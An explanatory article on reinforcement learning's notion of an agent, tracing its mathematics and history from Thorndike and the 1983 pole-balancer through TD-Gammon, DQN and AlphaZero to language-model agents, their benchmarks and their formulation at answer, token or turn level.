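# Reinforcement learning's idea of an agent, and how far it fits language-model agents

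## What did reinforcement learning mean by an agent?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from the consequences of its own actions. The system is called an agent, and the world it acts on is called its environment. When the agent acts, the environment changes and the agent receives a number called the reward, which is high if things went well and low if they went badly. The agent isn't told what the right action would have been, so it has to work that out over many attempts. Its aim is to get as much reward as possible in the long run, which can mean accepting less now.

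Before large language models, machine learning's standard idea of an agent came from reinforcement learning. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who gave the field its modern form at the University of Massachusetts Amherst from the late 1970s on, received the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Developers now apply the same vocabulary to programs built around a language model, which can run commands, search the web or edit files on a user's behalf. Whether the vocabulary fits those programs depends on its original meaning, which was fairly exact.

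Unlike reinforcement learning, most machine learning is supervised. Each training example comes with its correct answer, such as the label "cat" for a photograph of a cat, and the system adjusts itself to bring its output closer to that answer. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, carefully distinguishes this from trial and error because researchers have confused the two since the 1950s. An error measures how far an output is from a known right answer, whereas a reward only grades what happened. Whoever gives the reward need not know the right answer or even see the action. A coach, for example, can judge a throw without knowing anything about the nerve signals that produced it.

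So the agent has to supply the variety itself by trying alternatives. These need not be random. Barto points out that they can come from a very sophisticated source, as long as the outcome of a trial is not completely known beforehand. The agent then has to associate whatever works with the situation in which it worked, so that it has less searching to do next time.

### The loop and its mathematics

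An agent is a decision maker that receives information from its environment and acts on it "in an ongoing closed-loop interaction", in the words of Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*. The usual treatment chops this interaction into time steps. At step t the agent receives the state Sₜ and picks an action Aₜ; one step later the environment returns a reward Rₜ₊₁ and a new state Sₜ₊₁. A stretch of experience is then a sequence:

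S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

"State" is a stricter word here than in ordinary speech. It means a description of the situation that leaves out nothing relevant to what happens next. For a thrown ball, position alone will not do, since a ball at the same height may be rising or falling; position and velocity together will, more or less. A task whose states all have this property is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for what follows from what, which Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's main textbook, write as

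p(s′, r | s, a) = Pr(Sₜ₊₁ = s′, Rₜ₊₁ = r | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a)

The formula gives the probability of landing in state s′ with reward r if the agent takes action a in state s. Nothing earlier than s appears on the right-hand side. By the Markov property, adding the whole history before step t would not change this probability.

The agent's side of the loop is its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state:

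π(a | s) = Pr(Aₜ = a | Sₜ = s)

A policy may be a lookup table, a formula or a neural network with billions of weights. In this framework, learning means changing the policy to get more reward.

More reward over what period? The usual answer is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the reward on the next step counts. Barto borrows the word "tactical" for this objective and explains that it fails because most steps bring no reward, so a purely tactical learner cannot learn to set up a later one. As γ approaches 1, the objective becomes "strategic". A discount factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite when the task has no end. Many tasks do end, and an episode is one attempt at such a task, from a starting state to the finish, after which the environment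 resets.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there, on average, if it keeps to a given policy:

v_π(s) = E_π[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

E stands for the average over everything chance might do. The policy belongs in the definition, because the same chess position is worth more in the hands of a better player. And since the return from now is just the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step, values obey a recursion that carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

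v_π(s) = E_π[Rₜ₊₁ + γ v_π(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

For the best possible policy, the average over the agent's own choices gives way to a maximum over actions a:

v*(s) = maxₐ E[Rₜ₊₁ + γ v*(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

An agent that knew v* and the rule p could act optimally without learning anything more. At each step, it would look one step ahead and pick the action with the highest sum of reward and discounted value.

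Real agents rarely see the full state. A poker player sees one hand of cards and the bets. The partially observable version of the problem, the POMDP, keeps the hidden state Sₜ but gives the agent only an observation Oₜ, drawn with probability Pr(Oₜ = o | Sₜ = s). One observation is then a poor basis for action, and the policy has to use the history

Hₜ = O₀, A₀, O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ

or some summary of it. The classical summary is the belief, bₜ(s) = Pr(Sₜ = s | Hₜ), which is the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has seen and done. Beliefs have the Markov property even where observations lack it, so a POMDP is an MDP again, only with beliefs for states and usually far too large to solve exactly. In practice designers settled for less. Barto asked only that the input be rich enough for the learner to tell when two situations have the same or similar futures.

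### Learning values from experience

Suppose an agent enters a corridor of three cells at the first, walks to the second and then the third, and receives a reward of 1 on leaving the third. The other steps bring no reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The last cell has value 1, since the reward comes on the next step. The middle cell has value 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the first has value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

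That calculation needs a map of the corridor. An agent without one can start with a guess V for each cell and correct it as it walks, using temporal-difference learning, TD for short:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

The term in brackets is the TD error. It is the difference between what the agent predicted one step ago and what it has reason to predict now, which is the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the cell it has reached. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose α is 0.5 and all estimates start at zero. On the first pass, the estimates for the first two cells stay at zero, because each leads to a cell whose estimate is also zero. When the agent leaves the third cell, it gets a reward of 1 where it predicted 0, so that cell's estimate moves halfway, to 0.5. On the second pass, the second cell leads to a cell whose estimate is now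 0.5, so its own estimate becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225, and the third cell's estimate rises to 0.75.

| | First cell | Middle cell | Last cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After pass 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Information about the reward spreads backward by one cell per pass. Oddly, the agent learns from its own guesses. Its estimate for the middle cell improves because its estimate for the last cell has improved, even though no reward arrives on that step.

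TD is slow in this corridor. An agent that waited until the exit and then moved each cell's value halfway toward the actual return would have 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5 after a single pass. TD is more useful when outcomes are noisy and routes share cells. If a second door opened onto the middle cell, an agent entering there could immediately use what it had learned on the old route. In the 1988 paper that set out these methods, Sutton argued more generally that they need less storage, spread the computation more evenly, converge faster and predict better than methods that wait for the final outcome. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto call the chapter on TD the most important one for the subject.

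The corridor offers no choices, so the agent there only predicts. Two common methods extend prediction to choosing actions. The first keeps a separate policy, the actor, beside the value estimates, the critic. A positive TD error means things went better than expected and makes the actor more likely to repeat the action it just took, while a negative error makes it less likely to. The second, Q-learning, estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state and moves it toward the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented Q-learning to control engineers as a simple, direct method for Markov decision problems whose transition probabilities are unknown.

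Either way, the learner faces credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions were responsible for a delayed reward. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, named the problem in 1961.

### Where the picture came from

Psychologists described learning from reward before digital computers existed. In 1911 Edward Thorndike stated the law of effect, which says that when satisfaction closely follows an animal's response to a situation, the animal becomes more likely to respond that way when the situation recurs, and that discomfort makes the response less likely. Alan Turing turned something like this into a machine design in 1948. When the machine had no instruction for a situation, it would choose an action at random and record the choice as tentative. A pain signal would cancel all tentative records, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent.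 Turing did little more with the design. In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark used a digital computer to simulate a small neural network that learned from reward.

Barto traces how the idea then faded. Near the end of their 1954 paper, Farley and Clark hoped that such a network might classify patterns and generalize, and their next paper was entirely about that. Classification does not need trial and error, and learning from labelled examples works better. The best-known neural networks of the following years, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron and Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff's ADALINE, were pattern classifiers that learned by error correction. Widrow and Hoff still described theirs as a boss looking for a better worker "by trial and error", so the field could believe it was still studying trial-and-error learning after it had largely stopped.

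Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 was the major exception. It looked some moves ahead, scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features such as piece advantage, and chose moves that led toward the best score. Playing against itself, it adjusted the weights to bring the score of the current position closer to the score of the positions the game was heading for. It was therefore learning a value function from its own later estimates, and Sutton names it as the earliest known use of a temporal-difference (TD) method. It learned to beat Samuel, but not expert players.

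Bellman had meanwhile reached the same recursion through optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system to optimize some measure of its performance. His dynamic programming works backward from the end. In the corridor, it would assign 1 to the last cell, 0.9 to the cell before it, then 0.81, and finish in one sweep. The method is exact, but it needs every transition probability in advance and has to visit every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. TD learning reaches the same values through many forward runs, without being given the transition probabilities, and concentrates its computation on the states the agent encounters. Barto found no sign that Samuel and Bellman knew of each other's work, and neither cites the other. Reinforcement learning took the MDP from Bellman's line of work, along with the habit of treating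 a task as a fixed mathematical object separate from the learner.

A. Harry Klopf, a physiologist working for the US Air Force, brought the idea of an agent back into machine learning. Klopf held that single neurons are hedonists, each adjusting its connections to get more of a local equivalent of pleasure and less of pain. He also disliked the then-dominant idea of homeostasis, that living things work to keep their condition constant, and thought intelligence was a matter of maximizing. In an interview, Communications of the ACM's *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton recalls Klopf's complaint that "machine learning had lost the idea of agents that could learn" because it had become pattern recognition. Klopf got the Air Force to fund a project at Amherst to find out whether his idea had merit. Barto joined as a postdoctoral researcher, and Sutton about a year later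 as a graduate student. Their final report, Barto and Sutton (1981), covers the three years from September 1977 and gives the objective as testing whether "goal-seeking elements" could serve as components of intelligent machines. The textbook is dedicated to Klopf's memory.

The complaint was mostly fair. Besides Samuel, Soviet researchers worked on learning automata in the 1960s, and Widrow himself published a paper on "learning with a critic" in 1973, but these efforts were scattered. Barto and Sutton went through the early literature to see whether Klopf's ideas were new, and agreed that the field had neglected real trial-and-error learning.

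### The pole-balancer of 1983

*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) made the case with a small experiment, a simulation of a cart on a short track with a pole hinged on top. At every time step the controller must push the cart left or right with a fixed force. It receives the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole, but has no model of the physics. The only feedback is a signal that is −1 when the pole falls too far or the cart hits the end of the track, and 0 otherwise. A fall may come long after the push that made it unavoidable, so the task is almost purely a problem of credit assignment.

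The researchers took the task from Donald Michie and Roger Chambers, whose program BOXES had learned it in 1968. *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars* (Politis and Licata, 1983) describes how BOXES worked. The program divided each of the four variables into a few ranges, and each combination of ranges was a box. Each box stored an instruction, left or right, which was initially chosen at random. When the cart entered a box, a clock started for that box, and when the pole fell, the box recorded how long the pole had stayed up. Over repeated trials, each box kept whichever instruction had kept the pole up longer. Its weakness was that it learned only when the pole fell, so it learned less often as it improved.

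The 1983 system kept the boxes and replaced what was inside. One element, the actor, held a weight for each box and pushed right or left according to the sign of that weight plus some random noise. A second element, the critic, learned a prediction p for each box of how much punishment lay ahead. The actor did not learn from the raw failure signal r. It learned from

r̂ₜ = rₜ + γpₜ − pₜ₋₁

which is the TD error again. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the cart moves from a box with prediction −0.8, close to disaster, into one with prediction −0.2. The outside signal is 0, but r̂ is 0.95 × (−0.2) + 0.8 = 0.61, so the actor gets immediate credit for the rescue. Suppose instead that the pole falls from a box where the critic predicted −0.9. Then r̂ is −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, a mild rebuke, since the real mistake came earlier. Each box also kept a fading trace of the push it had last chosen, so that credit and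 blame reached recent choices most strongly. The system could now learn at every step of a trial, including trials in which it never failed.

*Learning by State Recurrence Detection*, a 1987 conference paper by Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal, reports that the 1983 system kept the pole up for over 60,000 time steps before finishing its hundredth trial. For the original BOXES, it reports 72,000 steps after 600 trials. The 1983 system therefore improved the speed of learning more than the final level of skill. In Barto's own simulation of BOXES, according to Politis and Licata, the program averaged only about 4,000 steps after about 100 trials.

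Rosen and colleagues tested how much the critic contributed by running the actor with and without it, in ten runs of 100 trials each. At the end of training, the system averaged 1,578 steps before failure without the critic and 131,297 with it, about eighty times as many. This is strong evidence that learned predictions can stand in for missing rewards. But the system did even better, reaching 400,736 steps, when they replaced the critic with a simple rule that rewarded it for returning to a box it had already visited, with more reward for a quicker return. Repeating earlier states is a good way to balance a pole but a bad way to do most other tasks. The critic has lasted because it doesn't assume that repetition is useful.

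When Politis and Licata rebuilt the system at a research institute in Michigan, they found an error in the Massachusetts simulation program. With the error corrected, the pole reached its limits within a single time step and the controller could learn nothing. The method worked once they lengthened the pole from 0.25 metres to 10 so that it fell more slowly. In a typical run, the controller then passed 10,000 steps on the 28th trial. The learning rule therefore replicated, but the absolute step counts depended on the details of the simulation. The original agent also learned quickly largely because its designers had drawn good boxes by hand. Charles Anderson, the third author, later built a version that had to find its own representation of the situation, and according to Rosen and colleagues it needed 10,000 trials on average to reach 7,000 steps.

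### What the picture took for granted

In 1992 Sutton introduced a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* on the subject and wrote that part of its appeal was that it is, in a sense, "the whole AI problem in a microcosm". A pole-balancer perceives, acts, learns, copes with delay and uncertainty, and pursues a goal, and on this view a mind does the same on a larger scale. It is a bold claim to rest on a cart and a stick. It also explains why the assumptions behind the pole-balancer became assumptions about agents in general:

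- **A fixed boundary.** The designer decides before learning begins what counts as agent and what counts as environment, by a rule about what the agent can control. The line need not follow the skin: Barto warned against equating the actor with a whole animal, and placed the critic inside the animal as well.
- **Learning from scratch.** The agent begins with weights at zero and gets its skill from its own trials. The mathematics never required this, and the hand-drawn boxes already broke it.
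- **Learning without end.** Acting and learning are one process, and the pole-balancer changed its weights as it went. Sutton still regards it as a defect of deep learning that a network "has to learn and then be frozen", as he told Communications of the ACM.
- **Planning as an extra.** An agent can do well with no model of its world. Sutton's later work added one, in a design called Dyna, along with multi-step actions called options, and in the same interview he objects to the common belief that reinforcement learning leaves no room for reasoning.
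- **Reward as the whole of the goal.** One number per step is enough to express what the designers want, a claim Sutton named the reward hypothesis.
- **The agent as a seeker of reward.** People describe such an agent as trying to maximize reward. The equations are more modest. They use the return to define which policies are better, and a policy is only a table of probabilities. The pole-balancer's actor contained a weight for each box and no representation of the failure signal at all.

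Language models come from the tradition Klopf complained about. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by drawing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. In pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of mostly human-written text and adjust its weights to make the actual next token more probable. This is supervised learning, because the text supplies the right answer every time. Sutton, in his interview with Communications of the ACM, puts such models "clearly on the side of learning from humans" rather than from experience, though he grants that developers also use reinforcement learning as a tool in building them. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop, in which ordinary software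 called the harness carries out some of the model's output as actions and feeds back the results. For example, when asked to repair a program, the model writes a command to run the tests. The harness executes the command and adds the error message to the model's context, the text it takes as input. The model then writes a change to the code, and the loop repeats until the tests pass or the harness stops it.

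## How far did agents trained from scratch get before language models?

Reinforcement learning's first large success came in backgammon, a dice game in which two players race their checkers around a board. The game has more than 10²⁰ positions, too many for a table with one value per position, like the one for the corridor. At IBM in the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro used a neural network instead and trained it with temporal-difference learning, as he describes in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995).

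The network's input was the number of checkers each side had at each location. On every roll, TD-Gammon listed the legal moves (about 20 on average), scored the position each would lead to, and played the move with the best score. It did this for both sides. It received a reward only at the end of the game, based on who won and whether the result counted double. The network's weights started out random, so its early play was random too, and the first games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. Within a few thousand games, it had learned elementary tactics, such as hitting exposed enemy checkers. It had no recorded expert games to learn from and no expert concepts built into its input, but after 200,000 games it played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had both.

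For the versions of TD-Gammon that played champions, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the input, and later a short look-ahead search. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three of the world's top players. Version 2.1, after 1.5 million training games, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For thirty years, experts had answered certain opening rolls with a bold move called slotting, and a program that only imitated experts would have copied it. TD-Gammon's analysis showed that slotting was inferior, and the move has virtually disappeared from tournaments.

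Attempts to repeat the feat in chess, Go and checkers went less well. Tesauro had a good explanation based on backgammon's dice. The dice push play into unfamiliar positions, so the program explores automatically. They also help ensure that even random play eventually ends and produces a reward. Without dice, a program that plays only itself can settle into a narrow range of positions and learn a poor strategy that happens to work there.

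### From screen pixels to world champions

Many researchers came to regard backgammon as a special case. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) revived the approach. It introduced DQN (deep Q-network), an agent from the London AI company DeepMind that played 1980s video games. The agent's input was the last four screen images, enough to show motion, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Its output was an estimated return for each of a game's 4 to 18 joystick actions. The reward was the change in score, reduced to +1, 0 or −1 so that the same settings would work for every game.

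DQN used Q-learning, but it stored its last million frames and learned from random samples of them. It did this because successive frames look almost alike and what the agent sees shifts as its play improves, which can make a neural network's learning unstable. DQN began by choosing every action at random and reduced the share of random actions to a tenth over the first million frames. After 10 million frames per game, it beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three: Breakout, Enduro and Pong. It was far behind people on games such as Space Invaders, which need longer-range strategy.

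Agents did even worse in games with rare rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb, jump and avoid a skull before scoring anything, and random button-pressing almost never gets that far. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) got round this by starting the agent from points in the game that human players had reached. Scores improved substantially, but people had done the exploring for the agent. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a system succeeded on a set of 57 Atari games in 2020, using an extra controller that managed how the agent learned in each game.

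DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without them. It received the recent positions of the stones, could play on any of 361 points or pass, and got +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, guided by its network. The move it chose after searching was usually better than the network's first guess, so the developers trained the network to predict both that move and the eventual winner. The improved network then made later searches better. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

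AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, on thousands of specialized chips, and then won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Chess programmers objected that the match settings had handicapped Stockfish. In a longer match that DeepMind published the next year, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. The training was not entirely from scratch, because the designers gave both programs the exact rules of the game, so the search could always work out what a move would lead to.

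OpenAI Five had no such search. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map that neither side can see in full. It read about 16,000 numbers from the game's programming interface instead of the screen, and picked an action several times a second for each of its five characters. A game took some 20,000 actions, so winning or losing gave little information about which actions had helped, and OpenAI added smaller rewards for things like kills and gold. Training took ten months, during which both the game and the network changed. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, Farhi and colleagues, 2019) lists among its main contributions "surgery", a way to carry learned weights over to a changed system instead of starting again. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Both sides had to choose from 17 of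 the game's more than 100 characters.

The table below converts this experience into the time one person would need to play as much without a break.

| System | Training experience | Pace of play | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, bare board | 200,000 games | 10 minutes a game (assumed) | 4 years |
| DQN, for each game | 10 million frames | 15 recorded frames a second | 8 days |
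| AlphaGo Zero | 4.9 million games | 1 hour a game (assumed) | 560 years |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 1 hour a game (assumed) | 5,000 years |
| OpenAI Five | 10 months on many machines | the game's normal speed | 45,000 years |

The last figure in the table is OpenAI's own. The figure for DQN depends on how frames are counted, because the console shows 60 a second but the agent acted on only every fourth one. DeepMind put a later run of 50 million frames at about 38 days of play, which is correct only if the 50 million excludes the skipped frames. The table assumes the same for DQN's 10 million. If the 10 million includes the skipped frames, DQN played for less than two days. Even that is a lot of practice for Breakout, which a person can pick up in minutes, helped by what they already know about balls and walls.

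### Skill stayed in the game that taught it

DQN and AlphaZero had general learning methods, but the skills they learned were specific to one game. DQN used the same design for all seven Atari games but trained a separate network for each, starting from random weights. Nothing learned in Pong carried over to Breakout, although both games consist of hitting a ball with a paddle. AlphaZero also needed a new network for each board game.

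Trained agents could also fail after a small change to the same game. In 2017 researchers at the company Vicarious trained a standard deep reinforcement learning agent on Breakout. When they then moved the paddle slightly up the screen, the agent's score collapsed. It had evidently learned which movements led to points for particular arrangements of pixels, but little about bouncing balls that would apply to a new arrangement.

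OpenAI hoped to fix this by training agents in a wide variety of programs. In December 2016 it released Universe, a platform for doing so. MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016) reported that it included more than a thousand games, along with desktop programs such as web browsers. The agent received the pixels on the screen and sent back keystrokes and mouse movements, as a person would. The journalist Mott, writing at the launch, quoted OpenAI's aim of a single agent that could "flexibly apply its past experience" to unfamiliar environments. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, thought the whole field was about to turn in this direction. In *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI, Clark (2016) suggested that the new strategic battleground was environments and computation rather than fixed datasets.

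Universe did not produce that agent. Within two years OpenAI had retired it in favour of a collection of old console games.

### Why web pages were harder than Go

Tesauro recognized much of the difficulty in 1995. He pointed out that a program learning a game can simulate the whole environment and so generate almost unlimited experience, whereas a program learning to trade shares may have only a fixed amount of past data. All the successes above relied on simulation. Their simulators ran fast or in thousands of copies, the rules or the score gave an exact measure of how well the agent had done, and starting a new game took almost no effort.

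An ordinary website responds at its own speed. It shows no score, so someone has to decide what counts as booking the right flight. A purchase may be impossible to undo, and the page may look different next week. Universe connected to its programs through a remote desktop in real time, and in many games it had to read the score off the screen with image recognition. As a result, it lost much of the speed that had made the earlier results possible.

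Rewards on the web are also rare. Suppose a booking form has five fields with 20 options each, and only one of the 20⁵, or 3.2 million, ways to fill it in is right. An agent that chooses at random will need millions of attempts on average before its first reward, even if it already knows how to open a menu and select an option. An agent that moves a mouse pointer around at random will take far longer.

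Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *World of Bits*, addressed these problems directly by building a platform for web tasks, on which the agent again used low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Some tasks used small artificial pages, such as one where the agent had to click a named button. For real websites, they paid crowdworkers to write questions that a site could answer and to demonstrate how to find the answers. They recorded the traffic between browser and site during the demonstrations and replayed it later, which gave the agent an unchanging offline copy that it could reset. The copy was only approximate because it lacked any pages that nobody had visited during the recording.

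Human demonstrations also dealt with the rare rewards. The agents first learned to copy the crowdworkers, then improved through reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues report that agents trained this way could complete "a range of" the tasks, a modest result compared with AlphaZero's. A DeepMind team reported human-level average performance on an extended set of the small tasks only in 2022, using 2.4 million human demonstrations that took about 6,300 hours to produce.

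Agents did not always need human demonstrations. *Learning to Navigate the Web* trained a DQN agent to fill in forms with up to 100 elements, following instructions with 14 million possible versions. The agent reached a 100% success rate on several difficult World of Bits tasks by practising on simpler instructions that were generated automatically. Trial and error could therefore work on a web page, at least when the page was artificial and researchers could produce as much graded practice as they liked, which they still could not do for the open web.

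### Where language-model agents stand now

Language-model agents now do this kind of work better than the people they were compared with. The usual test is OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop involving files, spreadsheets, creative software and system settings. People scored 72.4%, according to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*. As of August 7, 2026, the best agent system scored 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% using roughly the interface that Universe offered, without access to the hidden structure of the windows and without writing code as a shortcut.

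The human figure is not an upper limit, because it dates from the original version of the test, before its maintainers fixed more than 300 faults, and the people tested were students rather than experts in each program. Unlike the web in 2016, the benchmark runs its desktop in a virtual machine that resets after every attempt and uses a script to check the result.

Longer tasks leave more room for failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the September 2026 model of that name scored 72.6% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld, at roughly 40 minutes per task. That score includes partial credit, and the share of tasks an agent finishes completely can be much lower. In July, Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) listed the Chinese model Qwen 3.7-Plus at 21.5% with partial credit and 2.8% when only fully completed tasks counted.

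These agents can now play unfamiliar games well too. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. The head of the foundation that runs the test states in OpenAI's announcement that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A system that plays a new game well on the first attempt is close to what OpenAI wanted from Universe.

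The broadest measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It converts scores on mostly software tasks into a time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Skilled people first do each task against the clock. METR then fits a curve to the model's results, which in its simplest form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model itself works, which is usually much less. Success rates can also vary widely between tasks of about that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always solved about a third and always failed another third.

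In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the horizon doubled every four months on the original plot and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take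 people changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026) estimates in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Most of METR's tasks can be checked automatically, as the games could, and progress is slower on tasks that can't. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers judge them. The researchers found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. But the models are improving at this too. A year earlier their designs were "clearly below the bar", and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above" it.

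## How is a language-model agent described and trained in the same terms?

In Pong, one action is clearly one setting of the joystick, after which the game moves on. A language model writes text, which researchers can count as one long action or as thousands of short ones. They have settled on three ways of counting. The choice determines what the agent's state is, what the environment contributes, and how finely training can assign credit to different parts of the agent's work.

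### An answer, a token or a turn

The simplest approach is to treat the model's whole reply as one action. The state is the prompt, the reward is a score for the reply, and the episode ends after that one step. Nothing the model writes affects what it sees next, because the next prompt comes from a dataset. Researchers call a one-step task like this a bandit problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn raw language models into chatbots, normally works this way, with the score coming from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the practice "very distinct from traditional RL", which seems fair, since the model goes through the usual loop of state, action and reward only once.

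The token-level description follows the way a model writes, one token at a time. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The reward is zero until the last token. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026), a survey of how such training assigns credit, applies this description to models that write out long chains of working before they answer. A hard competition problem in mathematics can take 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, so the single step of the whole-answer description becomes tens of thousands of steps.

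If the reward comes only at the end and there is no discounting, both descriptions lead to the same basic update. The probability of a reply y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, making the reply more probable means raising the log-probability of every token in it, with equal weight. Treating the whole reply as one action and treating each token as an action lead to different training when a designer wants to weight tokens differently or to discount. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first of 40 turns still gets about two thirds of the final reward. The first of 1,000 tokens would get only 0.00004 of it, so training would barely change the opening of a reply. Developers usually avoid this by setting the discount factor to 1.

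Neither description accounts for anything that happens between tokens. When an agent runs a test suite, the error message enters its context, but the policy did not choose those words. The turn-level description therefore treats everything the model writes before the environment responds as one action. The state is the actual condition of the world, such as the files on a disk or the records in a database, and the agent sees only part of it, so the task is a POMDP. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, illustrate this with WebShop, a simulated online shop. The observation is the current page and the shopping instruction. The model reads the whole history and writes an action, such as a search or a click on the "buy now" button. The environment then returns the next page, a reward and a signal indicating whether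 the episode is over. Chance can affect every turn, because a request may time out or a page may have changed.

| | Whole answer | Token | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The prompt and the tokens so far | The world, which the agent sees only in part |
| Action | The complete reply | The next token | Everything the model writes in one turn |
| Transition | The episode ends | The token joins the text | The environment responds, often unpredictably |
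| Reward | A score for the reply | The same score, after the last token | Usually success or failure at the end |
| Steps per episode | 1 | Hundreds to tens of thousands | About 5 to more than 100 |

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison in two columns. It describes "traditional" preference-based training as having a single prompt state, text as the only action, a deterministic transition to the end, and one score r(a) to maximize. It describes "agentic" training as having a changing state that the agent only partly observes, actions that can be text or tool calls, uncertain transitions, and a discounted sum of step-by-step rewards to maximize.

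Their table captures the main change but simplifies a lot. It has no column for tokens, although the training methods they describe later adjust token probabilities. The agent in their formulas chooses each action from the current observation alone, so it would forget a file it had read two turns earlier. Liu and colleagues correctly give the policy the full history. Their discount factor is always below 1, contrary to common practice. The preference-based column also includes verifiable rewards, such as a match with a known answer, which don't depend on anyone's preferences. They also treat plain-text actions as leaving the environment unchanged, which is wrong if the environment includes a customer who reads the text.

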